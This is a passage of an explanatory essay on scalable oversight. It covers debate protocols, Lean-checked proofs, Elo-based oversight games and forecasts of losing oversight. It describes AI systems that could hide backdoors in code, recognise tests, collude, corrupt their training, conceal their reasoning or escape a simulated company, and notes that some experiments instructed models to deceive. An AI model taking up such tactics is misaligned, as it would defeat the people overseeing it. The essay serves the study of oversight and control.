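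That number can be constant and still be too large to be practical. With the constants in the printed protocol, settling one challenge would take millions of human judgements even when $K$ is 1. The constants come from a proof that such a method exists, and a usable version would need far smaller ones.

### Putting odds on each part

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the prover, again breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a part and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off his estimate was.

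Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, and Bob's estimate for that part will be off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. She therefore gains very little from a flaw that she can't find herself.

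The difficulty is that Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. If a correct argument has 100 parts that must all hold, he can give each a 99 per cent chance of being true. Treated as independent, those estimates leave the conclusion with only a 37 per cent chance, although Alice cannot show that any one of them is far off. To let honest arguments win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require them to be *stable*. If each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

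$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. To reverse it, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Each favourable study therefore needs a one-in-four chance of being wrong before the majority is certain to change, so $\rho$ is 4.

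Alice must also be able to answer every part she divides the question into. If she can't, or can't find a stable way to divide it, she will lose even when her original claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safer kind of failure because it rejects some good arguments instead of accepting bad ones. In the drug programme, the institute might have to turn down an excellent plan because the case for it depends on one delicate chain of reasoning.

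Bob's computation also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ when Alice divides a claim into $q$ parts, which is about a billion for ten parts. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a successful lie on a rare and important one. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. A revision dated July 2026 corrects the error.

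### Stronger guarantees and a firm limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability requirement but gives Bob a simpler job. He can challenge one part of Alice's argument, or win by showing that the argument as a whole is too sensitive to small errors.

Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says 66 do. If the claim is false, no more than 49 really support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66, and Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching an error by checking one of them at random. If she says only 50 papers support the claim, one error would reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let him reject the argument for being so fragile.

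When the debate continues through $d$ levels of smaller claims, Bob catches a lie with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, so he needs on the order of $\rho^d$ attempts to be likely to succeed. For $\rho = 4$ and five levels, $\rho^d$ is 1,024, whereas a full search with 99 parts at each level would examine more than nine billion claims. Li and colleagues also prove that honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. This is considerably stronger than the guarantee of prover-estimator debate, which holds on average.

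There is also a proof that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can succeed with substantially fewer than $\rho^d$ questions. Better debating rules alone therefore won't solve the problem of fragile arguments. To do better, researchers would have to use some known structure in how people judge.

Chen and colleagues question whether debate needs two AI systems. They object that it assumes equally able debaters, one of which argues for the truth. That is an awkward assumption for a minimal-trust architecture, even if nobody has to know in advance which debater is honest. They show that a single untrusted prover is enough when a small fraction of wrong answers from the oracle would not change the conclusion. If a false conclusion requires at least 1 per cent of the answers to be wrong, checking 300 at random will find a wrong one about 95 per cent of the time. They also cite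 a proof that no efficient method of this kind can exist for computations that depend on every answer being right.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the work this takes by letting the verifier rewind the prover. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different one. The prover has no memory of the earlier question, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit together. In a small experiment with an image classifier standing in for the human judge, the verifier consulted the classifier about 76 times to check computations that used it up to 67 million times.

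The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, so it does not weaken as AI systems improve. But it fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier does not rewind. The method is therefore a poor fit for an AI agent with internet access or a permanent notebook. Drexler wanted components that retain nothing between decisions for much the same reason.

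### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer program can sometimes take over the judge's work entirely. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the checker. This guarantee holds even if whoever wrote the proof is dishonest and far more intelligent than any mathematician.

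In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that an internal version of its Astra model had produced on ten long-standing problems. Quartz (2026) reported that the release included a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs without "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated the arguments into Lean.

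The checker cannot tell whether that translation is faithful. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, for example, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0, and a carelessly written theorem involving subtraction may be true for a trivial reason. A theorem may also be true because nothing satisfies its assumptions. "Every even prime greater than ten is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. A dishonest prover could hide a trick like this in a definition far from the theorem itself, so someone who knows the field has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, but it still requires human judgement.

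The 2023 debate paper contains a harmless example of such a mismatch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified one of their main theorems in Lean, but the protocol they formalised differs from the printed one in a few details, including the constants. They tell readers to trust the formal constants if unsure.

OpenAI published a much larger collection in October 2026. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Many of the 722 manuscripts come with Lean proofs. For the others, readers must again judge an argument from a powerful source that they have no firm reason to trust. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presented an earlier model's attempts at ten research problems, that the correctness of such work is hard to establish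 without expert review. If an expert needed two weeks for each manuscript, one person would take almost 28 years to review all 722.

The formally verified results are some evidence that the same model's other results are correct, but this evidence is about the process that produced them and could mislead. A model will fail to formalise an argument that contains a real error, so errors may be more common in the manuscripts without a Lean proof.

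### When the size of the gap does not matter

In the Elo formula that Engels and colleagues use, a guard's chance of success falls as the opponent's rating rises. But in the dispute over the payments, Alice's ability has no effect on the judge's task. The same can be true of other disputes if people can break the question down, check the final steps and count on the honest side to find its argument.

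Breaking the question down helps only if a false answer always leaves a false part for someone to challenge. Arithmetic guarantees this for totals. Irving and colleagues are less sure about questions that require weighing different kinds of evidence. They suggest one debater could summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they expect this to work cleanly only when the considerations combine simply, such as by addition. The later results also require the answer to be stable, meaning it does not depend on a handful of uncertain parts.

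Checking the final step of a debate may require little knowledge of the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof in advanced mathematics, in which Alice accepts three statements full of terms the judge has never seen but rejects a fourth that follows from them. A judge who knows basic logic can rule against her. They admit that readers may be uneasy with this, since a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical. People may also reject a true premise that both debaters accept because it conflicts with what they already believe. Experiments are needed to find out how well human judges do.

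The requirement that honest arguments can be found is the easiest to overlook. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justifiably confident of things they could not prove to a layperson step by step, because their confidence comes from long experience. An AI may be in the same position. In the drug programme, a model trained on data about a million compounds might correctly predict that a new one will damage the liver but have no argument that the institute could check, so a dishonest opponent could win by asking for one.

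Even when all of this holds, a gap in ability between the two debaters still matters. Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is much stronger, it may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. They propose using the same model for both, which makes the debaters equally capable but gives up the differences in training that Drexler relies on to prevent collusion.

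## The case that a wide enough capability gap defeats human oversight

A weak judge can settle a dispute between much stronger debaters if they can reduce the dispute to points the judge can check, and if the honest debater can find the argument for its side. The pessimistic case is that at least one of these conditions will fail once AI systems are far enough ahead of people.

Karnofsky describes how this might look at Magma, his imaginary AI company. When the staff ask an AI to improve the company's security, it can suggest changes that look like clear improvements but create security holes it could use later. It can tell a test from a real opportunity to seize power, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it is safe. It can disguise its internal structure from researchers who try to read it. Several such systems could also collude, or overwhelm the staff with false criticisms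 of one another.

Karnofsky assumes only that the systems could do these things, not that they want to. But he expects training would then give them many chances to deceive people, and would reward successful deception because it would look like good work. He thinks none of the safeguards he proposes for Magma would be enough from that starting point.

He thinks AI will more likely develop in a way that leaves supervisors some hope of keeping up, and he suspects that the people most confident of failure are often imagining a sudden leap from limited systems to extraordinary ones. But he warns that AI checks and balances might work at first, then fail once AI systems can see and do many things that people cannot. A single period in which the systems manage to corrupt their own training might be enough to cause that failure. If so, a company whose oversight methods have long worked at a small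 capability gap cannot infer that they will work at a large one.

### Disputes that people cannot follow

People could lose the ability to judge disputes between AI systems well before those systems could defeat every safeguard. An AI critic is useful to a human judge only if the arguments that convince people tend to come from systems telling the truth. Karnofsky worries that this connection may be too weak, either because AI systems might exploit human biases with points that would persuade people whether or not they were true, or because the subject might be too hard.

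Carlsmith's example of ordinary online workers evaluating new string theory shows how hard a subject can be. Suppose two AI systems disagree about a calculation. One claims that a symmetry of the theory makes certain terms cancel, and the other replies that quantum effects break the symmetry. A worker who asks what the symmetry is will get an explanation that relies on other unfamiliar ideas, each needing its own explanation. Splitting the calculation among thousands of workers makes each piece shorter, but a worker still needs years of physics training to understand one piece.

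A large team can outvote individual mistakes only if its members do better than chance. If 101 workers each had a 55 per cent chance of backing the right side, and erred independently, the majority would be right about 84 per cent of the time. If a skilled liar reduced each worker's chance to 45 per cent, the majority would be right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding workers would lower that figure further.

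Developers already hire specialists instead. Situational Awareness' *IIIc. Superalignment*, a 2024 essay on supervising AI systems more capable than people, reports that pay for this kind of work rose within a few years from a few dollars to about $100 an hour for people who could handle very hard science questions. It predicts that even the best experts with plenty of time will soon not be good enough.

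### Clients who cannot tell what is wrong

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that people cannot safely hand over intellectual work they do not understand. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some drawn in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

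Wentworth discusses plans to have AI do AI safety research, but his argument applies to any work that people could not do themselves. A client may misunderstand a truthful answer. A client may also be unable to tell an expert from a confident fraud, and a developer has the same problem when deciding which of an AI's answers to reward. Worst of all, the client may not notice that anything has gone wrong. People usually improve a method by finding and fixing its failures, which they cannot do if they never see them.

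Debate helps a judge choose between answers, but it assumes that someone has asked the right question. Suppose an institute that wants a drug for lung infections asks its AI systems which compound clears the infection fastest. Even if the proposers and critics all answer honestly and correctly, the institute could end up with a drug that the bacterium becomes resistant to within a year. A good adviser would bring up resistance unprompted, but an institute that knew nothing about resistance might not be able to tell this adviser from one that was changing the subject.

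Better tools can prevent some of these mistakes. Wentworth tells a story about pilots who kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. A small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem. Similar aids could help people use AI, but their designers need to know which mistakes to prevent.

Wentworth therefore advises clients to learn more about the subject. He expects a client with partial knowledge to do noticeably better than one with none, so on his account oversight gets gradually worse as the gap widens.

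### When checking is easier than doing

A review posted beneath Wentworth's essay objects that he neglects the main source of hope, which is that people can understand and check ideas they could not have invented. The reviewer argues that the world would look very different if this were mostly false. In that world, someone who had solved AI safety would be no better at convincing other researchers than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer still wants people to move one step at a time, think for a long time about each AI proposal, and put up strong guardrails against superhuman deception, though nobody yet knows how to build such guardrails.

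Both Wentworth and the reviewer could be right, since checking work can be easier than producing it and still be too hard. Checking a string theory calculation takes less skill than inventing it, but it still takes a string theorist. As AI produces more difficult work, checking it may also get harder, until no human expert can do it.

Checking an answer tends to be easiest when it comes with something anyone can test. If an AI claims to have factored a large number, a short program can multiply the factors to check. A claim that something is absent is much harder to check. Suppose an AI writes a program that takes a 64-bit number as input. A user can quickly confirm that the program gives correct results for a thousand inputs, but a hidden flaw might appear on only one of the $2^{64}$ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years, so somebody has to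 understand the code to rule out a flaw.

Situational Awareness uses much the same example to explain why human ratings stop working as a way to train AI. If a developer asks raters whether some advanced code contains a *backdoor* (a hidden flaw that someone can exploit later), the raters will not know, so the developer has no basis for rewarding safe code or penalising unsafe code.

Many safety questions have this form. A company may want to know that a plan has no hidden purpose, or that an AI will never turn against its users. If a critic finds a backdoor in a program, anyone can easily check the finding by trying the input that triggers it. If the critic finds nothing, the human judge still has to work out whether the program is safe, or whether the critic missed a flaw or decided not to mention it.

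### Measuring the gap with games

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight weakens as the capability gap grows. They had language models play both guard and opponent, then gave each model an Elo rating for each role. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

They assume that a model's rating in a game, $E$, depends on its general rating, $g$, in the following way:

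$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

The graph is flat below the minimum ability $g_1$ and above the ceiling $g_2$. Between them, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill at the game.

Engels and colleagues first tested this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can win on their next turn, because the other player can only move to a number from 17 to 20. The same reasoning works backwards through 11, 6 and 1, so the first player can always win by starting with 1. The researchers asked language models to write programs that play the game. Performance stayed low for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once the models found the winning strategy, which even a far more intelligent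 player could not improve on.

They then studied four games that more closely resemble oversight. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often nested oversight would succeed with the best number of steps when the strongest opponent is 400 points above the first guard in general ability.

| Game | The guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
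| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one secret killer among them | Both sides improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | Judges improve, debaters stay about level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program that passes its original tests | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company over five simulated months | Guards improve, opponents stay about level | 9.4% |

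Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is hardly better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin. A guard playing at random would almost never win the other three games, so comparing raw success rates makes Debate look far safer than the others.

The third column is more encouraging than the fourth because, in every game except Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the guard more than the opponent. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for oversight tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which a cleverer opponent gains little.

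Even the result for Backdoor Code is less alarming than it first appears. An opponent lost if its backdoor didn't work, and stronger models won more often mainly because they were better at programming one that did. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to escape the guard's notice.

### What the games leave out

The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no guard faced an opponent 400 points above it. Engels and colleagues calculated the figures for that gap by extending the lines they had fitted to their results, assuming that neither side's performance would level off. They ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models.

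The researchers also told the opponents to deceive, and a model following that instruction may behave differently from one that has learned to deceive in training. In Wargames, a third language model narrated the story and decided at the end whether the AI had escaped, so the AI only had to invent a good escape plan for a story, which is much easier than carrying one out.

Some of the simplifications helped the guards. The backdoors only had to pass automated tests, and many would have been obvious to a person. Real attacks can spread across several files. The debaters always argued against each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

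Others made the guards' work harder. In Backdoor Code, the guard had no critic from a different developer to point out suspicious lines. It judged each program by the majority of five verdicts, all from the same model. The games therefore test the guard's own ability much more than they test a minimal-trust architecture, in which several different systems examine the work before a person decides.

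### Do small steps keep supervision in range?

Optimists reply to Karnofsky's worst case that even if AI improves very suddenly, a developer could probably make a less capable version of a powerful system, for example by running it with less computing power. People could then work up to the full version through nested oversight. Karnofsky finds this a plausible reason to think nobody will be stuck with a very large gap, and wrote in 2022 that he did not know the counter-argument.

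The Elo model that Engels and colleagues use suggests one, because the guard has to win at every step. Suppose that general ability improves guards and opponents at the same rate, point for point, and that a total gap of 400 points is divided into $n$ equal steps. Let $A$ be the guard's built-in advantage, meaning the number of points by which it outrates an opponent of equal general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

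$$p(n)=\left(1+10^{(400/n-A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

The following figures come from this formula and are illustrations, not measurements.

| Number of steps | No advantage | Advantage of 400 | Advantage of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 31% | 88% |

If the guard has no built-in advantage, dividing the gap into smaller steps makes oversight less likely to succeed. A guard wins only half the time against an opponent of equal ability, so a chain of two steps can succeed at most a quarter of the time, however small the steps are.

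With a 400-point advantage, the guard beats an otherwise equal opponent ten times out of eleven. Two steps of 200 points are better than one of 400 because each contest is much easier. But the guard still loses one contest in eleven even when there is no gap, so ten steps give it so many chances to lose that the chain does worse than a single 400-point step.

Small steps help much more when the gap is very wide and the guards have a large advantage. With a gap of 2,000 points and an advantage of 800, a single step would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, whereas eleven steps would succeed about 73 per cent of the time. So the optimists are right that going gradually can work where a single step would almost certainly fail. But their plan depends on oversight being much easier than evading it, and smaller steps do not create that advantage.

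A 73 per cent success rate is also poor by the standards of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues mention that United States policy calls for a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to stay below one in 10,000 per year.

Karnofsky himself notes that each round of using trusted AI to train a stronger system brings a fresh risk that the safeguards will stop working. Engels and colleagues express this as a half-life, the time after which people have an even chance of still being in control. If every round has a probability $p$ of causing a permanent loss of control, and rounds happen at intervals of $\tau$, the half-life is

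$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\log(1/2)}{\log(1-p)}\,\tau$$

With a 1 per cent risk per round and a new round every month, the half-life is 69 months, or a little less than six years. If AI development sped up and rounds came weekly, it would be about 16 months. Developers can lengthen the half-life by making each round safer or by running rounds less often.

All of these calculations assume that the rounds are independent. But developers may learn from one round how to make the next safer. The guards may also share a weakness, and an opponent that discovers it could get past every later guard.

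In a chain of AIs where each supervises a slightly more capable one, people directly supervise only the first. As the chain grows, people fall further behind the latest system, so they have to rely on reports from the earlier systems or find another way to check what that system is doing.

### Evidence that may become harder to get

One way to oversee AI systems is to watch them closely for signs of bad behaviour, without judging the quality of all their work. *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines how long this is likely to remain possible. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities, and identifies more than twenty ways people could lose the ability to audit AI systems, monitor them or investigate incidents.

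Taylor points out in a summary of the work that this oversight is less demanding than training a superhuman AI to behave well. The researchers also consider only the period before AI can do all AI research by itself. If they are right, oversight could weaken well before AI systems reach the abilities in Karnofsky's worst case.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes existing oversight techniques as largely effective on current systems, and Taylor's personal view is that developers can usually catch an AI that deliberately misbehaves. The concern is that these techniques depend on features of current AI systems that may not last.

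| Source of evidence | Why it is useful now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Models often work through a task in text that people can read | Models may reason without writing their thoughts down |
| Actions | Some harmful actions are plainly harmful | Other harmful actions may look ordinary |
| Tests before release | Models have had limited ability to manipulate tests | Models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour |
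| Memories and messages | Systems store memories and communicate in text | Future systems may use numerical codes, or keep learning after release |
| Internal activity | Researchers can interpret some of what happens inside a model | Models may develop concepts that people do not share |

Taylor and colleagues consider written reasoning the most informative of these sources at present. If an AI deletes a file during an experiment, someone who sees only the action could take it for routine tidying, but the AI's notes might show that it was removing evidence of a mistake. Techniques for reading a model's internal activity might one day provide this information without the notes, but most are still too immature.

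Taylor regards growing capability as the main cause of the problem, since a more capable AI is better at recognising a test and does work that people find harder to understand. But developers' design choices also contribute, such as adopting a system with no readable reasoning. The experts disagreed about whether such systems will replace those that reason in text. If developers avoided systems without readable reasoning, people could keep a valuable source of evidence even as the capability gap grew.

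Training can also make the evidence unreliable. Karnofsky warns that if Magma rewarded an AI whenever its internal activity looked honest, the AI might learn to make dishonest activity look honest too. He suggests it may be better to use such methods only for testing. Taylor and colleagues likewise recommend that developers keep the most informative sources of evidence out of training and have backups that would not fail for the same reasons.

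The forecast is based on interviews, published research and the researchers' own judgement. They do not claim to have measured a general decline in oversight. They recommend that developers start tracking the features oversight depends on, because some could otherwise disappear unnoticed.

### More work to check

A laboratory could also lose control of its work even while its checking methods improve. Chan and colleagues, who define the oversight gap, distinguish *oversight demand*, the amount of oversight a process needs, from *oversight capacity*, the ability to provide it. Capacity includes expertise, staff and monitoring tools. A company may use less capacity than it has because oversight costs money and slows work.

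Suppose every change to a laboratory's software needs a review. Its researchers write 150 changes a day, and its reviewers can check 200. The laboratory then starts using AI, which raises the number of changes to 600, and gives the reviewers AI tools that double their capacity to 400. At least 200 changes now go unchecked each day, or 300 if managers in a hurry have only 300 reviewed. Oversight has fallen behind even though each reviewer can check twice as many changes as before.

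AI can raise or lower both quantities. It might make fewer errors than people, which would reduce demand. It also leaves detailed records of its work, and a company can monitor it continuously, which human employees would not accept. But Chan and colleagues expect that faster progress could raise the stakes of each decision. They also warn that researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. The capability gap would then widen both because AI improves and because people lose skill.

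Chan and colleagues propose ways to find out which effects are stronger. A company could instruct an AI to sabotage experiments in a realistic but isolated copy of its systems, then record how often its normal checks catch the sabotage. It could also compare how many faults got through in finished work under different levels of review. Repeating these measurements with each new generation of AI would show whether oversight was weakening as the gap grew. However, an AI told to commit sabotage may behave differently from one that decides to do it.

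## The case that big-picture questions are easier to oversee

People might still be able to judge an AI's advice about what a company or country should do after they can no longer check its code or proofs. Some researchers expect the capability gap to stay narrower on big-picture questions than on technical ones. If so, human judges might keep real influence over the most important decisions even when they can't follow the details.

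The argument has four steps:

1. Developers train AI systems on what they can score soon and often, so the systems gain skill fastest on tasks with quick results.
2. Big-picture decisions produce results late and rarely. AI systems learn little from them, so their lead over people should be smaller there.
3. A judge can follow a dispute more easily when the debaters are only a little ahead.
4. AI systems can therefore be far ahead on the details of a question while people can still weigh the whole.

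A developer who can test a program in one minute can run more than half a million tests a year on a single machine. A ten-year industrial strategy gives one result per decade, and nobody can rerun the decade to check whether the strategy or luck produced the result. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* lists long-horizon planning and execution among the important bottlenecks for AI, though newer systems could change that.

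Slow feedback holds people back too, so the second step works only if it holds AI systems back more. This is plausible if AI owes much of its advantage in programming to millions of scored attempts, more than any person could make in a lifetime. Without scored attempts, AI has to rely on the written record, which people can also read, though much less of it.

The third step fits the Elo formula that Engels and colleagues use, in which a guard wins more than one time in three when it is 100 points behind its opponent, and one time in eleven when it is 400 points behind. Carlsmith takes nearly the opposite view of big-picture questions, because a judge has little to test an answer against.

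### Why extra ability may help less over long horizons

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 paper by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, makes the main case that AI's advantage shrinks as time horizons lengthen. Its subject is whether AI could seize control from humanity. Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in fields such as software engineering and hacking, and they assume for the sake of argument that somebody will build a successful AI with long-term goals. But they argue that such an AI would face people with powerful AI tools of their own, so a takeover could happen only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful than any others in several key fields.

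Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. They expect the AI engineers to help the first firm greatly, but doubt that the AI chief executive would give the second much of an advantage.

Their distinction between short-term and long-term goals depends mostly on how long feedback takes. Designing a bridge may take months, but they call it a short-term goal because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Choosing shares to hold for the next week is also short-term. A strategy to maximise a company's value over ten years is long-term, since nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has tried it.

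Part of their case is that the distant future is hard to predict however clever the forecaster. Advanced weather models easily beat simple rules for the next few days, but lose their advantage further ahead. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at $e$ and doubles every $T$ days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $E$. It then stays useful for

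$$t = T\log_2\!\left(\frac{E}{e}\right)$$

days. If the error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless at 1,024 times the starting error, it lasts 20 days. Measurements 1,024 times as accurate would extend it to 40 days, and a further improvement of the same size would add only another 20.

Barak and Edelman think business and politics behave somewhat like chaotic systems, though they don't claim that either is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to focus on moderately difficult questions, because a rule of thumb is good enough for the easiest ones and even sophisticated models do no better than guessing on the hardest.

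But prediction is only part of strategy. An AI that couldn't foresee the politics of the 2050s could still gather money, technology and allies, which would be useful whatever happened. Small short-run advantages can also add up to a large one without anyone planning fifty years ahead. If one company grows by 3 per cent a year and a rival that starts at the same size grows by 2 per cent, the first will be about 63 per cent larger after fifty years.

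The other part of their case concerns training. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only after $H$ steps, and each step has a probability $p$ of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is

$$(1-p)^H$$

If a system has a 5 per cent risk of failure at each step, it completes a ten-step task about 60 per cent of the time but a hundred-step task only about once in 170 attempts, so on long tasks it rarely has a success to learn from. AlphaZero, an AI that taught itself chess, could train on long games partly because chess has few legal moves and a program can return to an earlier position to try something else, which a government cannot do with a treaty.

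Barak and Edelman doubt that AI systems could make up for this by learning on the job. In a year, a worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about two million *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models process. Barak and Edelman expect developers to train future systems on about a trillion tokens. The essay equates this with five million years of a worker's reading, but its own figures give 500,000. Either way, a few years of experience would add little to the total.

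### What chief executives' test scores show

Barak and Edelman also look for evidence in people's careers. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to long-term leadership, leaders should come from the very top of the range in that ability. They use Swedish army test scores compiled by Dal Bó and colleagues for men in several occupations.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
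|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher than the heads of large companies and earn a third as much. But among chief executives, scores rise steadily with company size, which suggests that ability does matter for leading a company.

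In his reply, Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's language-model alignment team according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, called this the weakest part of the essay. Chief executives also need experience and other abilities that the tests don't measure, and companies don't always choose the best candidate. Edelman agreed that it might be the weakest part. He added that good evidence on how much intelligence helps with long-term planning is very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty.

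Christiano also questioned how much long-term planning requires long-term training. Language models learn a good deal about how events unfold over years, although they are trained only to predict the next piece of text. He suspected that most planning consists of short pieces of reasoning about distant events. An AI could draft a strategy, list the likely responses and revise it in an afternoon, using skills it had practised on shorter problems. He thought that developing new concepts or understanding a field deeply might still depend on longer experience.

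A reader's comment beneath the essay raises a related doubt about calling science short-term. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned the outline into a proof. By contrast, the commenter points out, many companies aim for a good next quarter and many politicians for re-election. Someone's job title is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead they plan.

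### From competing with AI to overseeing it

Barak and Edelman argue that people with AI tools could compete successfully against an AI with long-term plans. The claim that people could oversee AI advice about long-term plans is stronger. A firm can compete successfully by doing about as well as its rivals, even if all of them are guessing. But an overseer has to tell good advice from bad, and knowing that the adviser is also guessing doesn't help much with that.

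The two cases also differ in what people trust. Barak and Edelman assume that the human chief executive's short-term AI tools have no long-term goals that would lead them to help a rival AI take over. In a minimal-trust architecture, overseers can't assume this about any single component.

Still, part of the essay applies directly to oversight. In Barak and Edelman's "AI advisor" model, an AI recommends a decision and explains how it would improve a measurable outcome, such as market share. People make the decision and evaluate the results. In their "AI CEO" model, an AI pursues a long strategy that has no short explanation and works only if people follow it to the end. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of what would follow from every possible reply. If each side had 30 legal moves, looking ten moves ahead would mean considering about 590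 trillion sequences, more than any person could check.

If complex strategies of this kind rarely work outside games, people could refuse to follow them, accept only advice that comes with an explanation they can check, and still get most of the benefit of a capable adviser. This is the essay's main support for oversight. Another comment on the essay objects that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that people can't match, whereas the essay's argument is about such strategies in general.

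Christiano agreed that AI systems will mostly be good at short-horizon tasks while people can stay competitive for longer on big-picture questions, and that this makes a minimal-trust arrangement easier to build. He was fairly optimistic that such an arrangement could keep working after AI systems somewhat exceed human ability. But he thought it very unclear how far beyond human ability it would work, and wanted research to find out.

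### Should a country back a licensing scheme?

Suppose a government is deciding whether to support an international treaty on AI. The treaty would require a licence to train any model using more than a certain amount of computing power, and international inspectors would check for secret training. Two AI systems prepare the cases for and against. Ministers have to make the final decision, although neither they nor their officials know as much as the AIs about chips, treaties or economics.

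Many of the facts in the two cases can be checked separately, by different people.

| Expert input | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| How often countries have broken similar treaties | Historians compare the AI's list with treaty texts and inspection reports |
| How many sites have enough chips for a very large training run | Officials compare sales records with electricity use and visit some of the sites |
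| What inspections would cost | The finance ministry compares the estimate with the budgets of existing inspectorates |
| How long licences would delay developers | Lawyers look at how long similar regulators take |

If one AI claims that 40 sites have enough chips and the other claims 55, officials can ask for both lists and examine the 15 sites in dispute. They need to know how to recognise a data centre, but they don't have to understand how either AI found the sites.

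Once the ministers have these facts, they still have to weigh the country's aims against the risks. Suppose that the scheme would cost £2 billion a year, including the benefits lost through slower AI development, and that it might prevent a disaster costing £1 trillion. Measured only in money, the scheme is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of the disaster by more than

$$\frac{2\text{ billion}}{1{,}000\text{ billion}} = 0.2\%$$

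or 1 in 500. Ministers can understand this comparison without being able to produce the cost estimate themselves. They can also question what it leaves out, such as whether money is an adequate measure of lives lost, or whether the country should let foreign inspectors into its data centres. An AI may know far more treaty law than they do, but that knowledge doesn't determine how much risk the country's citizens should accept.

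Facts and weighing are harder to separate than this suggests. Whether the scheme would reduce the danger by 1 in 500 depends on whether other governments would obey it and whether developers would find ways round it. The treaty record is relevant, but no historian could look up the answer. An AI with vast historical knowledge might make a better forecast than the ministers could, or its forecast might only be more persuasive.

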